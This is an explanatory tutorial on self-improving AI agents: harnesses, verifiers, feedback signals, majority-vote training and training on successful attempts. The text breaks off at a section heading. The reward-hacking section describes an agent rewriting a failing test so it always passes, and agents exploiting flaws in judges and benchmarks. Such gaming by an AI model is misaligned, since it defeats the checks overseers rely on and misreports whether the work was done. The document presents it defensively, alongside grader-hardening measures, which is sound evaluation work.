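# Self-Improving Agents from Automatic Feedback: Updating Weights, Prompts and Harnesses with Reward and Leaderboard Scores

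## What a self-improving agent changes and what tells it to change

A self-improving agent is an AI system that attempts tasks, is scored automatically, and uses the score to change itself so that later attempts go better. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and ordinary software that turns the text into actions such as running a command or editing a file. The agent can change through training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model, or through rewriting the instructions and code around the model. People still choose the tasks and the scoring method, but nobody has to judge each attempt, so the process can run unattended for thousands of attempts.

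Self-improving programs are older than language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved its play with experience, though its learning method never changed. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it relied heavily on its user to discard the bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design, needed no such user because it would alter its own code only after proving that the change would raise its expected future reward. Today's systems make the change, run the agent and look at the score instead of requiring a proof.

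### A coding agent and its parts

Software repair is the easiest case to follow, because a program can check the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches an example in which a login page lets people in when the password field is empty, and the agent must fix it. One test sends an empty password and another sends no password value, and the login code must reject both.

An *agent* consists of a model and a harness. The *model* takes in text and puts out text. Its *weights* are the numerical parameters, usually billions of them, that determine how likely each possible continuation is, and only training changes them. By itself, the model can write "run the tests" but cannot run anything. The *harness* is everything else in the agent: the standing instructions (prompts), the memory, the *tools* for reading files, editing them and running commands, and the control code that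 calls the model repeatedly until the job ends. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness checks the request before acting on it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether a person must approve, and whether the file is inside the project. The harness then runs the tool and returns the result as text for the model's next step.

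A harness may also contain *skills*, which are written procedures or pieces of code that the agent loads when a task needs them. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a tool is a single action, such as running a command, while a skill contains what the agent needs to achieve a whole goal, such as investigating a bug and writing the fix. Some engineers use *scaffold* to mean the harness, while others use it only for the harness's prompts and tool descriptions.

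Suppose the agent reads the login code, adds a line that rejects any password of length zero, and submits. The line handles an empty password but crashes when there is no password value, because a missing value has no length. The project already had a test for the second case that the agent could have run, but it submitted without running it. The whole attempt is a *rollout*, and the record of it (model outputs, tool calls, results, errors) is the *trace*.

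After the agent submits, a *verifier*, a program outside the agent, runs both tests. One fails, so the verifier returns a *reward* of 0. If both had passed, the reward would have been 1. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bugs from public Python projects, works in much the same way. A fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed.

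A *feedback signal* is any information about quality that comes back automatically after an attempt. A reward is a feedback signal in the form of a number to be raised. The crash message in the example is a much richer signal than the 0 because it shows where the code broke. A *leaderboard score* is a score or rank from an outside evaluation that accepts repeated submissions. None of these signals is the same as the goal. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed an evaluation on a simulated flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

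### The loop

Write θ for the weights and H for the harness, so that the agent is the pair (θ, H). On a task x it produces a trace τ, and the verifier R returns the reward r = R(x, τ). The quantity to raise is

J(θ, H) = the average of R(x, τ) over tasks x and over rollouts on each task.

The average must cover rollouts as well as tasks because a model's output is partly random, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When rewards are only 0 or 1, J is the agent's *pass@1*, the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt. One round of improvement goes as follows.

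1. The agent (θ, H) attempts a batch of tasks, which yields traces and rewards.
2. An *optimizer* takes these and proposes new weights θ′ or a new harness H′.
3. The changed agent, (θ′, H) or (θ, H′), attempts tasks in its turn.
4. A fixed rule compares the scores and keeps the change or drops it. The next round starts from whichever agent survived.

The agent that attempts the tasks is the *executor*. The optimizer for weights is a training algorithm. The optimizer for harnesses is usually a language model, which may be the same one the executor uses. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate coding agent that can open the code, scores and traces of every earlier harness, while *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the executor's own model as the optimizer. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a language model also chooses after each run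 whether to change the harness or the weights next. Some optimizers work from a *textual gradient*, which is written criticism saying how a piece of text should change to improve a later result. The name comes from TextGrad, a method that passes such criticism backwards through a system.

Much of the care goes into step 4. Zhang and colleagues score each proposed edit on held-in tasks, whose traces the optimizer learns from, and held-out tasks, whose traces it never receives. They accept the edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises. Suppose the current harness solves 20 of 40 held-in tasks and 10 of 20 held-out tasks, and an edit changes these counts to 24 and 9. They would reject this edit because the held-out score fell, even though the edited harness solves three more tasks in total. Weight training makes many small updates, and developers usually run this kind of comparison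 only on the versions they save along the way.

### One failure, two repairs

Suppose the agent attempts the login bug ten times. In two rollouts, it runs the project's tests before submitting, gets the crash message and fixes the line. In the other eight, it submits immediately. The rewards are two 1s and eight 0s, an average of 0.2.

In a simple step of reinforcement learning (training from rewards), the algorithm compares each reward with that average. The successes are 0.8 above it and the failures 0.2 below, so the algorithm shifts θ to make the model's outputs in the successful rollouts likelier, with a push proportional to 0.8, and its outputs in the failed ones less likely, with a push proportional to 0.2. The successful rollouts succeeded because the model output "run the tests" instead of "submit" after the edit. The step might raise the probability of that output from about 20%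 to 25%. The reward doesn't identify which output mattered, so whatever else the two successful rollouts had in common also becomes likelier, and it takes many rollouts on many tasks for such accidents to average out. The step doesn't change H, so the prompts and tools are the same and the control code still accepts untested work.

A harness edit starts from the traces, because the score alone would not be enough to identify what went wrong. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists several possible reasons for a fall in a benchmark score, including "forgot to run the tests before submitting", overconfidence on an ambiguous prompt and an invented command-line option. The first reason is plain in the eight failed traces, where "submit" follows the edit with no test command in between.

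*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a test for whether the harness is the right thing to change. The harness is at fault when the model identified the right fix, or solved the task on at least one retry, and the run still failed for a reason such as the loop ending before any test ran. The login bug, solved in two of ten attempts, is a harness failure by this test. If the tools worked, the relevant text stayed in view and every retry failed on the substance of the problem, the model is the limit and the optimizer should propose no change.

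So the optimizer writes a few lines of control code. When the model outputs "submit", the harness now runs the project's tests. If any fail, it sends the error message back to the model instead of ending the rollout, up to twice. Every rollout now reaches the crash message. If the model can usually repair the line after seeing that message, the score might go from 2 in 10 to 8 in 10 in one round. θ hasn't changed, so without the check the model would go back to submitting early eight times in ten. The check also has to run tests that the agent would have in ordinary use. If it ran the verifier's private copy, the agent would get feedback from the same tests that score it.

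The harness edit is readable text that a person can inspect and remove, and it affects only runs that use this harness. The weight update affects everything the model does afterwards, including work that has no tests, and nobody can tell what it changed by reading the parameters. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower, more expensive and more stable. Training changes how likely the model is to take actions the harness already allows, whereas a harness edit can add or remove actions or change their consequences. That is why NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* counts the harness, along with the tasks and the verifier, as part of the environment, and leaves only the model outside. The choice of harness can also have a large effect on performance, and Lee and colleagues cite a sixfold gap on one benchmark between harnesses around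 the same model.

### What can pass for improvement

A higher score after step 4 may not mean a better agent, because choosing changes by their scores favours those that happen to suit the particular tasks used, sometimes by luck. The tasks are therefore usually divided into three sets. The optimizer works from traces and rewards on the *search set*. Scores on the *validation set* determine which changes are kept. The *test set* is used only for the final measurement.

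In *Meta-Harness* the optimizer never receives test results, and Lee and colleagues run the test set only on the final candidates. The held-out tasks in *Self-Harness*, despite their name, are a validation set in the terms used here, because their scores help decide whether each edit is kept, even though the optimizer can't see their traces. With the model MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out tasks but only from 43.0% to 50.0% on the held-in tasks, which the optimizer could study. Some of the threefold larger gain on the held-out tasks is probably luck rather than better engineering, since the acceptance rule can keep edits that score well on those tasks by chance.

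*Overfitting* is a gain that depends on peculiarities of the tasks or the benchmark. If the optimizer had added the instruction "in login code, always handle a missing password", the agent would do better on the login task and almost nothing else. Running the tests before submitting helps on more tasks, though not in projects without tests.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent can earn a reward of 1 by rewriting the failing test so that it always passes, while the login stays broken. An overfitted agent, by contrast, does solve the tasks it was tuned on. Weng (2026) observes in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that the form of hacking depends on the signal. If another model acts as judge, the agent may learn tricks that work on that judge, and if the reward is a benchmark score, it may exploit flaws in the benchmark.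 Shah and Kathrotia's first defence is physical separation, which keeps grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that neither the executor nor the optimizer can alter.

*Test-time scaling* means using more computation on each task without changing the weights or the harness design. Suppose an agent solves any given task with probability 0.2 and gets five tries. Its chance of at least one success, called pass@5, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This can look like progress, but the agent's pass@1 is still 20%, and its user still needs some way to pick the good attempt out of five. Harness edits often add computation too. The test-before-submit check lengthens every rollout that fails it, and part of its benefit comes from effectively giving the agent a second try. Shah and Kathrotia therefore define the goal as raising the average reward subject to a cap on the tokens (the small units of text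 that a model processes) used per task. A fair comparison lets the old agent use as many tokens per task as the new one.

### Better answers, better agents, better improvers

An agent that runs a test, reads the error and corrects its patch has improved one answer but not itself. Ren and colleagues separate the agent's lasting configuration, θ and H, from its working state, such as the conversation so far and any intermediate plans. The working state normally vanishes when the task ends, so an agent that has changed nothing else starts the next login bug no better prepared than it was for the last one. The loop described above changes the lasting configuration, so that what the agent learns from one batch of tasks carries over to others.

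It is also possible to improve the optimizer: which traces it reads, how it generates candidates, what it remembers of past edits. A modest version is the subject of *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon thesis that includes tests of a prompt optimizer with a memory of its own that persists from task to task. Eric Zelikman and colleagues went further in 2023 with the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Weng sets out in equations. An improver I is a program that takes a solution s and a scoring function u, calls a language model M, and returns a better solution, s′ = I(u, s; M). Averaging the scores of its solutions over many tasks gives a score û for the improver itself. But the improver is a program too, so it can take its own code as the solution to improve:

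I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}; M).

Average performance on the tasks rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 as M, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The structure was the same in each case, and Weng concludes that recursion is not enough if the model cannot use it well.

An agent can score higher after ten rounds than after one even if its optimizer never got better. To show that the optimizer improved, one has to run the old and new versions on the same starting agent, with the same budget, and find that the new one gets further. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems whose gains are supposed to make further gains easier, makes the same distinction and finds that existing studies have shown improvement in the improving procedure only in limited settings.

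## Choosing a feedback signal and testing it before use

An agent can improve only in ways that its feedback signal measures. If the tests for a login page never leave the password blank, an agent whose code crashes on a blank password earns the same reward as an agent whose code handles it, no matter how many rounds are run. The main signals differ considerably in the resources they require and the failures they miss.

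| Signal | Cost of one score | Noise | What it misses | Updates it can drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail tests | Seconds to an hour of computing, plus the work of writing the tests | Low for a fixed piece of work, though the agent's own results vary | Anything no test covers, and how close a failure came | Weights and harness |
| Continuous measurement, such as runtime | A full run, often several | Varies with the machine and random seed | Qualities other than the one it measures | Weights and harness, including small gains |
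| Leaderboard score | An outside evaluation, often with a limit on submissions | Depends on the size of the hidden test | The reasons for the score | Mainly the choice between finished versions |
| Model judge | One or more model calls | Wrong verdicts, and biases towards high scores or one position | Faults the judge can't recognise | Weights from its scores, harness from its written reasons |
| The agent's votes | Dozens of rollouts per task | Falls as votes are added | Mistakes that most rollouts share | Mainly weights, on tasks with short answers |
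| The agent's preferences between attempts | Repeated attempts plus comparisons | As for a model judge | Mistakes the agent can't see in its own work | Mainly harness |

A pass or fail test gives the same reward to a program that barely works and to an excellent one. Continuous measurements separate them, which matters once most attempts pass. RSI Bench, a set of 45 AI research tasks from the company Scale AI, uses continuous scores throughout. As Yi and Gosai explain in *Introducing RSI Bench* (2026), each task comes with a working baseline, and the score is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes on a hidden test:

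score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline).

On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% scores 100 × 63/89, or 71. Attempts below the baseline get negative scores.

Many tasks, such as judging whether an edited photograph looks right, can't be checked with a unit test, so developers use a model as the judge. *RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved such a judge by having an agent write tools and skills for it from 100 examples of human preferences. The judge's average accuracy over four tests of image judgement was 47.4%, which was 5.3 points better than GPT-5. Despite this low accuracy, the judge could still serve as the reward for training an image model. Reinforcement learning can make use of a poor judge if its mistakes are scattered, but consistent mistakes are worse because training steers the model towards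 whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

Scoring an agent with several components can take too much compute when every score requires a run of the whole system. A single final score also doesn't show which component to change. In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each component. They ran the system up to that component, sampled two outputs, ran the rest of the system from each, and labelled as preferred the output that led to the better final result. The local rewards could then guide reinforcement learning for weights, prompt search and the choice of settings. Across five systems, the method beat strong baselines by an average of 11.92%. The reward models become less accurate as other components change, so the method keeps retraining them on small batches and accepts a change to a component only if the final score rises on a validation set.

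### How much information a signal carries

A result that everyone expected carries little information. For a pass or fail reward with success probability p, the information in one rollout, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a pass/fail outcome peaks at 1 bit, when the success rate p is 50%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives about 0.81 bits for two successes in eight rollouts and 0.54 for one in eight. At a 1% success rate the entropy is 0.08 bits, so it takes about twelve rollouts to learn as much as from one rollout at 50%.

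The problem is even worse for weight training than this figure suggests. In the simple step described earlier, if all eight rollouts in a group fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. This happens to 92% of groups at a 1% success rate, but to fewer than 1% of groups at a 50% success rate. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that the ratio of signal to noise in one rollout's contribution to the update is at most √p, where p is the success rate. At a 1% success rate, that limit is 0.1. Averaging n rollouts improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so it takes roughly a hundred rollouts for the signal to match the noise.

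These figures assume that the verifier is always right. *DIANOIA* (2026) shows that a written verdict that is sometimes wrong always carries less information than an exact check. If half of all attempts succeed and a judge misjudges 20% of both the successes and the failures, each verdict carries 1 − H(0.2), or 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit from an exact check.

Richer feedback signals can carry much more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the limit at 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. Both limits are optimistic. The written-feedback limit counts every possible text of that length, and most of those texts would be useless. The score limit assumes that all ten scores are equally common, but when Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models grade their own answers from 1 to 10 in *Mind the Gap*, the most common grade was 10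 for every model.

A trace can add the reason for a failure, as the crash message did for the login bug. *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) describes coding agents that left Python cache files in their patches, which often stopped the patches from applying cleanly. A patch that failed this way would get a reward of 0, just as a wrong fix would, but the trace could lead the optimizer to have the agent delete the files. However, an error message shows where a program stopped, which may not be where the mistake is. The login code crashes on the line that measures the password's length. If the cause is a form that fails to send the password, adding a check for a missing password on that line stops the crash but leaves the form broken.

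Leaderboards convey the least information per submission, but they can still do harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates that choosing the best of N finished candidates reveals at most log₂ N bits about the hidden answers, so picking one of eight runs reveals at most three bits. The choice can have a large effect on the score, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Publishing the full scores reveals more than the choice alone.

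### Whether a model can judge its own work

When nobody has built a check, the easiest judge to set up is the agent's own model. This can work even though the model has no more information when judging an answer than it had when writing it, because checking can be easier than producing. For example, checking a finished sudoku only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes, without the search needed to solve it.

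Song and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. They sample many answers from a model, have it grade them, and keep the ones it grades well:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model grades its own answers and keeps some of them. If 40% of all its answers are right and 50% of the kept ones are, the gap between the two is 10 points, and training on the kept answers can move the model's accuracy towards 50%. If the gap is zero, the grades pick out right answers no better than a random draw would, so the model can't learn anything from them.

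Their results on models from 2024 show that the gap depends on both the model and the problem. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point for every size of the open Qwen-2 model. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved only 8.8% on its own but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller ones had no gap because they couldn't reliably check a sudoku either. When the team repeatedly trained models on answers they had selected themselves to school mathematics problems, the gap vanished within two or three rounds. Newer models are far better at checking, but their errors are also subtler. With the judge held fixed, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger.

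The trivia result needs some qualification. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, but this gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order, confirming before stating, on real stock prices and basketball scores. Self-checking facts therefore helps mainly when a model has only half learned them. When some of the facts were changed and the models were trained on the new versions, they gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. An agent that relied on such a check could approve work based on outdated information.

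### Majority votes as a reward

A model can also check itself by taking a vote among its own answers to a question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test sets, a model's most common answer was right more often than a single answer. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, uses this vote to reward a model during weight training. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model respond to each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of the 64 responses, with a reward of 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise.

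The model was trained on questions from the benchmarks, without the answers. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the model had learned more than answers to particular questions.

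Early in the AIME run, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the true answer is 12, and ten rollouts give 7 three times, 12 once and six other wrong numbers once each. The vote makes 7 the label. The six other wrong answers don't match it and correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

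The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because whenever the vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. In the example, the three rollouts that answered 7 are rewarded and the one correct rollout is not. Useful training has to come from questions where the majority is right, or from habits that carry over between questions. Some of those habits may have little to do with mathematics. On MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially scored lower on the easiest questions (25.9%) than on medium-difficulty ones (36.3%). After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest questions, and its answers to them had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. At least part of this gain seems to come from the model learning to finish and present answers it could already find.

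Taking more votes reduces errors caused by bad luck in the sample, but not errors caused by a bias in the model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If each rollout is right with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time with 31 votes and about 2% with 101. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is wrong about 87% of the time with 31 votes and about 98% with 101. Extra votes identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, whether or not it's true, and you can't tell from the votes which case applies.

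Training then makes the majority answer more likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that one round of training run to its optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer with a 40% share would rise to 64% after one round and 83% after two. Actual updates are smaller but move in the same direction. They also trained on 25 single questions with a related reward based on the model's confidence, and in 22 cases training only reinforced the model's initial preference, right or wrong.

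On a training set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority voting at first matched training with true answers. Then the voting reward kept rising while real accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Runs stayed stable over 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but not with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved scores on other benchmarks, so such gains are not evidence that the votes were right. He et al. suggest that small sets change the model only locally.

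The outcome also depends on the model and the subject. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of model and benchmark and reported each run's final score rather than its best. Three of the 30 TTRL runs collapsed, as did 11 of 30 with RENT, a method that rewards confidence directly. One small Qwen model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on multiple-choice mathematics under TTRL. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers, which may make lucky hits rarer.

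Stricter voting can filter out weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires strong agreement before it treats an answer as correct, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. A wrong answer with strong agreement would still pass. Correcting it requires evidence from outside the model, such as the tool-based checks in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

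### Preferences between past attempts

Voting doesn't suit most agent work, because two good patches for the same bug rarely match word for word. Pan and colleagues' Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO) has the agent compare whole attempts instead and uses the comparisons to rewrite the harness. RHO needs records of past tasks but no grades.

1. A model rates the difficulty of each past task. An algorithm then picks ten that are hard and unlike one another.
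2. The agent attempts each of the ten three more times.
3. The model reads the three traces for each task, looking for mistakes within an attempt (self-validation) and for disagreements between attempts (self-consistency).
4. From these diagnoses it writes three candidate harnesses.
5. Each candidate attempts the ten tasks, and the model compares every result with one from the old harness on a scale from −10 to 10. The candidate with the best average replaces the old harness if that average is above zero.

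The team ran this with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One round took 103 agent calls and raised the pass rate on 100 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software jobs, from 59% to 78%. Meta-Harness, which grades its candidates with real answers, reached 62% after one round (41 calls) and 80% after ten (320 calls). RHO's gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Its score rose from 71% to 76% on Terminal-Bench 2, which is three more tasks out of 59, and from 29% to 37% on GAIA-2, a test of office-style work. The first gain could be due to chance, and perhaps the second could be too.

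The final choice between harnesses contributed little. On SWE-Bench Pro, the three candidates averaged 79% and the one RHO chose scored 78%. On the other two benchmarks, its choice beat the average by two or three points. The diagnoses seem to have mattered much more. When the optimizer received raw traces without them, the new harness scored 60%. When the diagnoses left out disagreements between attempts, it scored 56%, below the original harness. These drops are large, though the comparisons are noisy because candidates from the same run differed by several points.

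RHO has an advantage over voting on final answers because its traces contain the output of real commands, such as compiler errors and missing-file messages. This output is evidence from outside the model, even if the model has to interpret it. But RHO needs tasks that the agent can safely repeat, which excludes tasks like emailing a customer. Pan and colleagues warn that RHO can amplify mistaken preferences, and they recommend human approval for sensitive edits.

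### Testing the signal first

A bad signal can waste a long run, and finding the fault beforehand takes far fewer resources. RSI Bench has an unusually thorough procedure for this. Yi and Gosai list, in order, eight checks that a task must pass before it enters the benchmark.

1. Reviewers check that the proposal leaves room for improvement, has a realistic budget and states what must carry over from validation to the hidden test.
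2. Software runs 26 checks on the task's format, and a model reviews it against 43 criteria, 25 of which can block it.
3. A submission that changes nothing must come back invalid.
4. The organisers rerun the baseline to measure its mean and spread on the hidden test.
5. Agents attack the grader and ignore the task itself, and the organisers repair every weakness that lets an attack succeed.
6. Four leading agents attempt the task three times each under its real budget.
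7. A model reads the trace of every trial for rule-breaking before the score counts.
8. Two researchers check that the task is well specified, still hard for the best models, and able to separate weaker models from stronger ones.

Someone with a single task can run a smaller version of this check, starting by scoring the unchanged submission. If the task is to fix a login bug and the original code passes, the tests don't detect the bug. The next step is to rerun the baseline to see how much its score varies. Suppose a program takes 100, 104, 97, 102 and 97 seconds in five identical runs. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 3, so a single 98-second run after an edit is no evidence that the program got faster. Averaging nine runs would reduce the standard deviation of the result to about 1 second.

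The signal should then be tested on work whose quality is already known. For the login bug, the good examples would include two correct fixes written in different ways, to check that the tests don't require one particular solution. The bad examples would include the fix that handles an empty password but crashes on a missing one. RSI Bench has no separate step for this, though trials with agents of different strengths partly serve this purpose.

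Testing on known examples matters most for a judge, because when successes are rare, even a small error rate can reward more failures than successes. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and the judge passes all good work and 5% of bad work, then out of 10,000 attempts, 100 successes and 495 failures get a reward, so about five rewards in six go to failures. The same judge would work well enough for an agent that succeeds half the time. It also helps to show the judge each pair of attempts in both orders. Pan and colleagues found in pilot runs that their judge tended to prefer whichever attempt came second, so they always put the new harness's attempt first.

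Voting can be tested on a small set of questions with known answers, checked separately for each subject, because strong agreement doesn't establish that an answer is right. A short trial can also show how long voting is likely to work. He and colleagues trained seven models with deliberately aggressive settings and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and full training runs used 5.6 times as many tokens as the trials. Counting correct rewards requires known answers, although the team describes the measure as not needing them.

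The last test is to try to break the grader, which is only worth doing once the grader works on honest submissions. The attacking agent should have the same tools and file access as the agent that will later train or search against the score. Otherwise, it may miss exploits that the later agent will find.

RSI Bench repeats all eight checks on a task if anyone changes it after review. The tests are also worth repeating after the agent improves a lot, even if the grader hasn't changed, because the known bad examples came from a weaker agent and the stronger one will make different mistakes.

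## Training the weights on the agent's own successes

The simplest way to turn rewards into better weights is to train the model on its own successful attempts. Researchers call this *filtered behaviour cloning*, or *rejection sampling* because it rejects the failures. One round goes as follows.

1. The agent attempts each task several times.
2. The verifier scores the rollouts, and the algorithm discards every one with a reward of 0.
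3. Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind of training on examples, adjusts θ to make the model's outputs in the remaining traces more likely. The task description and tool results stay in each example as context, but the model doesn't train to produce them.
4. The updated model attempts the tasks again.

In the login example, the model would train only on the two rollouts that ran the tests before submitting, so nobody would have to write an example solution.

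### From STaR to research agents and robots

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers showed the model a few worked examples, had it write reasoning and an answer for every training question, and kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. Each round trained the original GPT-J again on the reasoning kept in that round, to limit overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone, 60.0% after training to give answers directly, and 68.8% after training with the loop.

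The gain was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1%. The loop needs some initial successes to train on, and the older model GPT-2 had too few to start it, even on addition.

The method is still in use. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that investigate a question and write up the answer, lists repeated training on self-produced data as one of two main ways to build their supervised training sets, alongside copying a stronger model. Developers often use supervised training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. As a baseline for a newer method, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) ran a robot-control model 30 times on each simulated task and trained a separate copy for each task on the successful runs.

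### Why failures teach nothing directly

Training on successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the average reward J fastest:

∇J = the average of R(x, τ) · ∇ log p(τ | x).

Here p(τ | x) is the probability of the model's outputs in rollout τ, and ∇ log p(τ | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make those outputs more likely. Rollouts with a reward of 0 add nothing to the average, while those with a reward of 1 contribute the same gradient as in supervised fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues derived this for STaR and noted that the match is approximate, partly because they took many training steps on each batch, so after the first step the samples came from an earlier version of the model.

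The reinforcement learning step described earlier also pushed down the probability of failed rollouts, because it subtracted the average reward, or baseline. Without a baseline, failed rollouts contribute nothing to the update. In the login example, the agent still becomes less likely to submit right after an edit, because it becomes more likely to run the tests. But the update would have been exactly the same if the eight failed rollouts had deleted the login page instead.

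Ignoring failures makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that an objective built only from successes has an upper limit, because the log probability of a success can't rise above 0. The log probability of a failure can fall without limit, so repeatedly lowering the probability of old failures can ruin a model.

### Easy tasks fill the training set

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks eight times each. It succeeds on 50% of its attempts at the 500 easy tasks and 1% of its attempts at the 500 hard ones. The easy tasks yield about 500 × 8 × 0.5 = 2,000 accepted rollouts and the hard tasks about 500 × 8 × 0.01 = 40, so 98% of the training data comes from easy tasks. About 461 of the hard tasks contribute nothing because the agent fails all eight attempts.

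*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in a popular training set built by rejection sampling from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The hardest problems were the largest group in MATH but accounted for only 10.5% of the accepted answers, and 51.1% of these problems had no accepted answers.

The remedies have different costs, which the example makes easy to compare.

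| Method | Rollouts | Easy samples | Hard samples | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every success | 8,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Keep at most one success per task | 8,000 | 498 | 39 | 7% |
| Count each hard success 50 times | 8,000 | 2,000 | 40, repeated | 50% |
| Sample hard tasks until each has four successes | 204,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

A cap per task discards most of the easy data but can't supply the missing hard successes. Reweighting evens out the totals, but the model sees the same 40 traces over and over and may memorise them. Extra sampling provides new material but takes 25 times the compute. That can be practical for short mathematics answers, which Tong and colleagues generated at about 35,000 per hour on one graphics processor. If a software agent takes half an hour per attempt, the extra rollouts would take about 100,000 hours of running time.

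Tong and colleagues tried two versions of extra sampling, with a limit on attempts so that sampling would stop even on impossible problems. One collected 40 correct answers per problem, and the other collected more for harder problems, up to 192. With about 590,000 examples in each training set, both versions beat ordinary rejection sampling on average over six mathematics benchmarks. A separate model wrote all the answers, so the results are evidence for balancing the data rather than for self-improvement.

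Taking equal numbers of successes from every task also makes training follow the gradient of the average *logarithm* of the success rate, so doubling a 1% success rate counts as much as doubling a 50% one. This is reasonable if the aim is to solve new kinds of task, but less suitable if users mostly bring easy ones.

Another remedy is to change the tasks as the agent improves. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) measures a model's accuracy on each task and selects mostly moderately difficult tasks. Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums partway through training. GPT-J then quickly improved on the original lengths and solved many sums with nine or ten digits, which it had never trained on, but training became less stable.

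Hints can help an agent succeed at tasks it otherwise always fails. For each question GPT-J got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint from the training example, so that it looked as if the model had worked out the answer unaided. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. Hints also raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.6 points because the model could rarely construct a solution even when given the answer.

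For the login bug, the hint might be the correct patch. An agent that has seen the patch may edit the right line without investigating the bug, and training on that trace could teach it to guess.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

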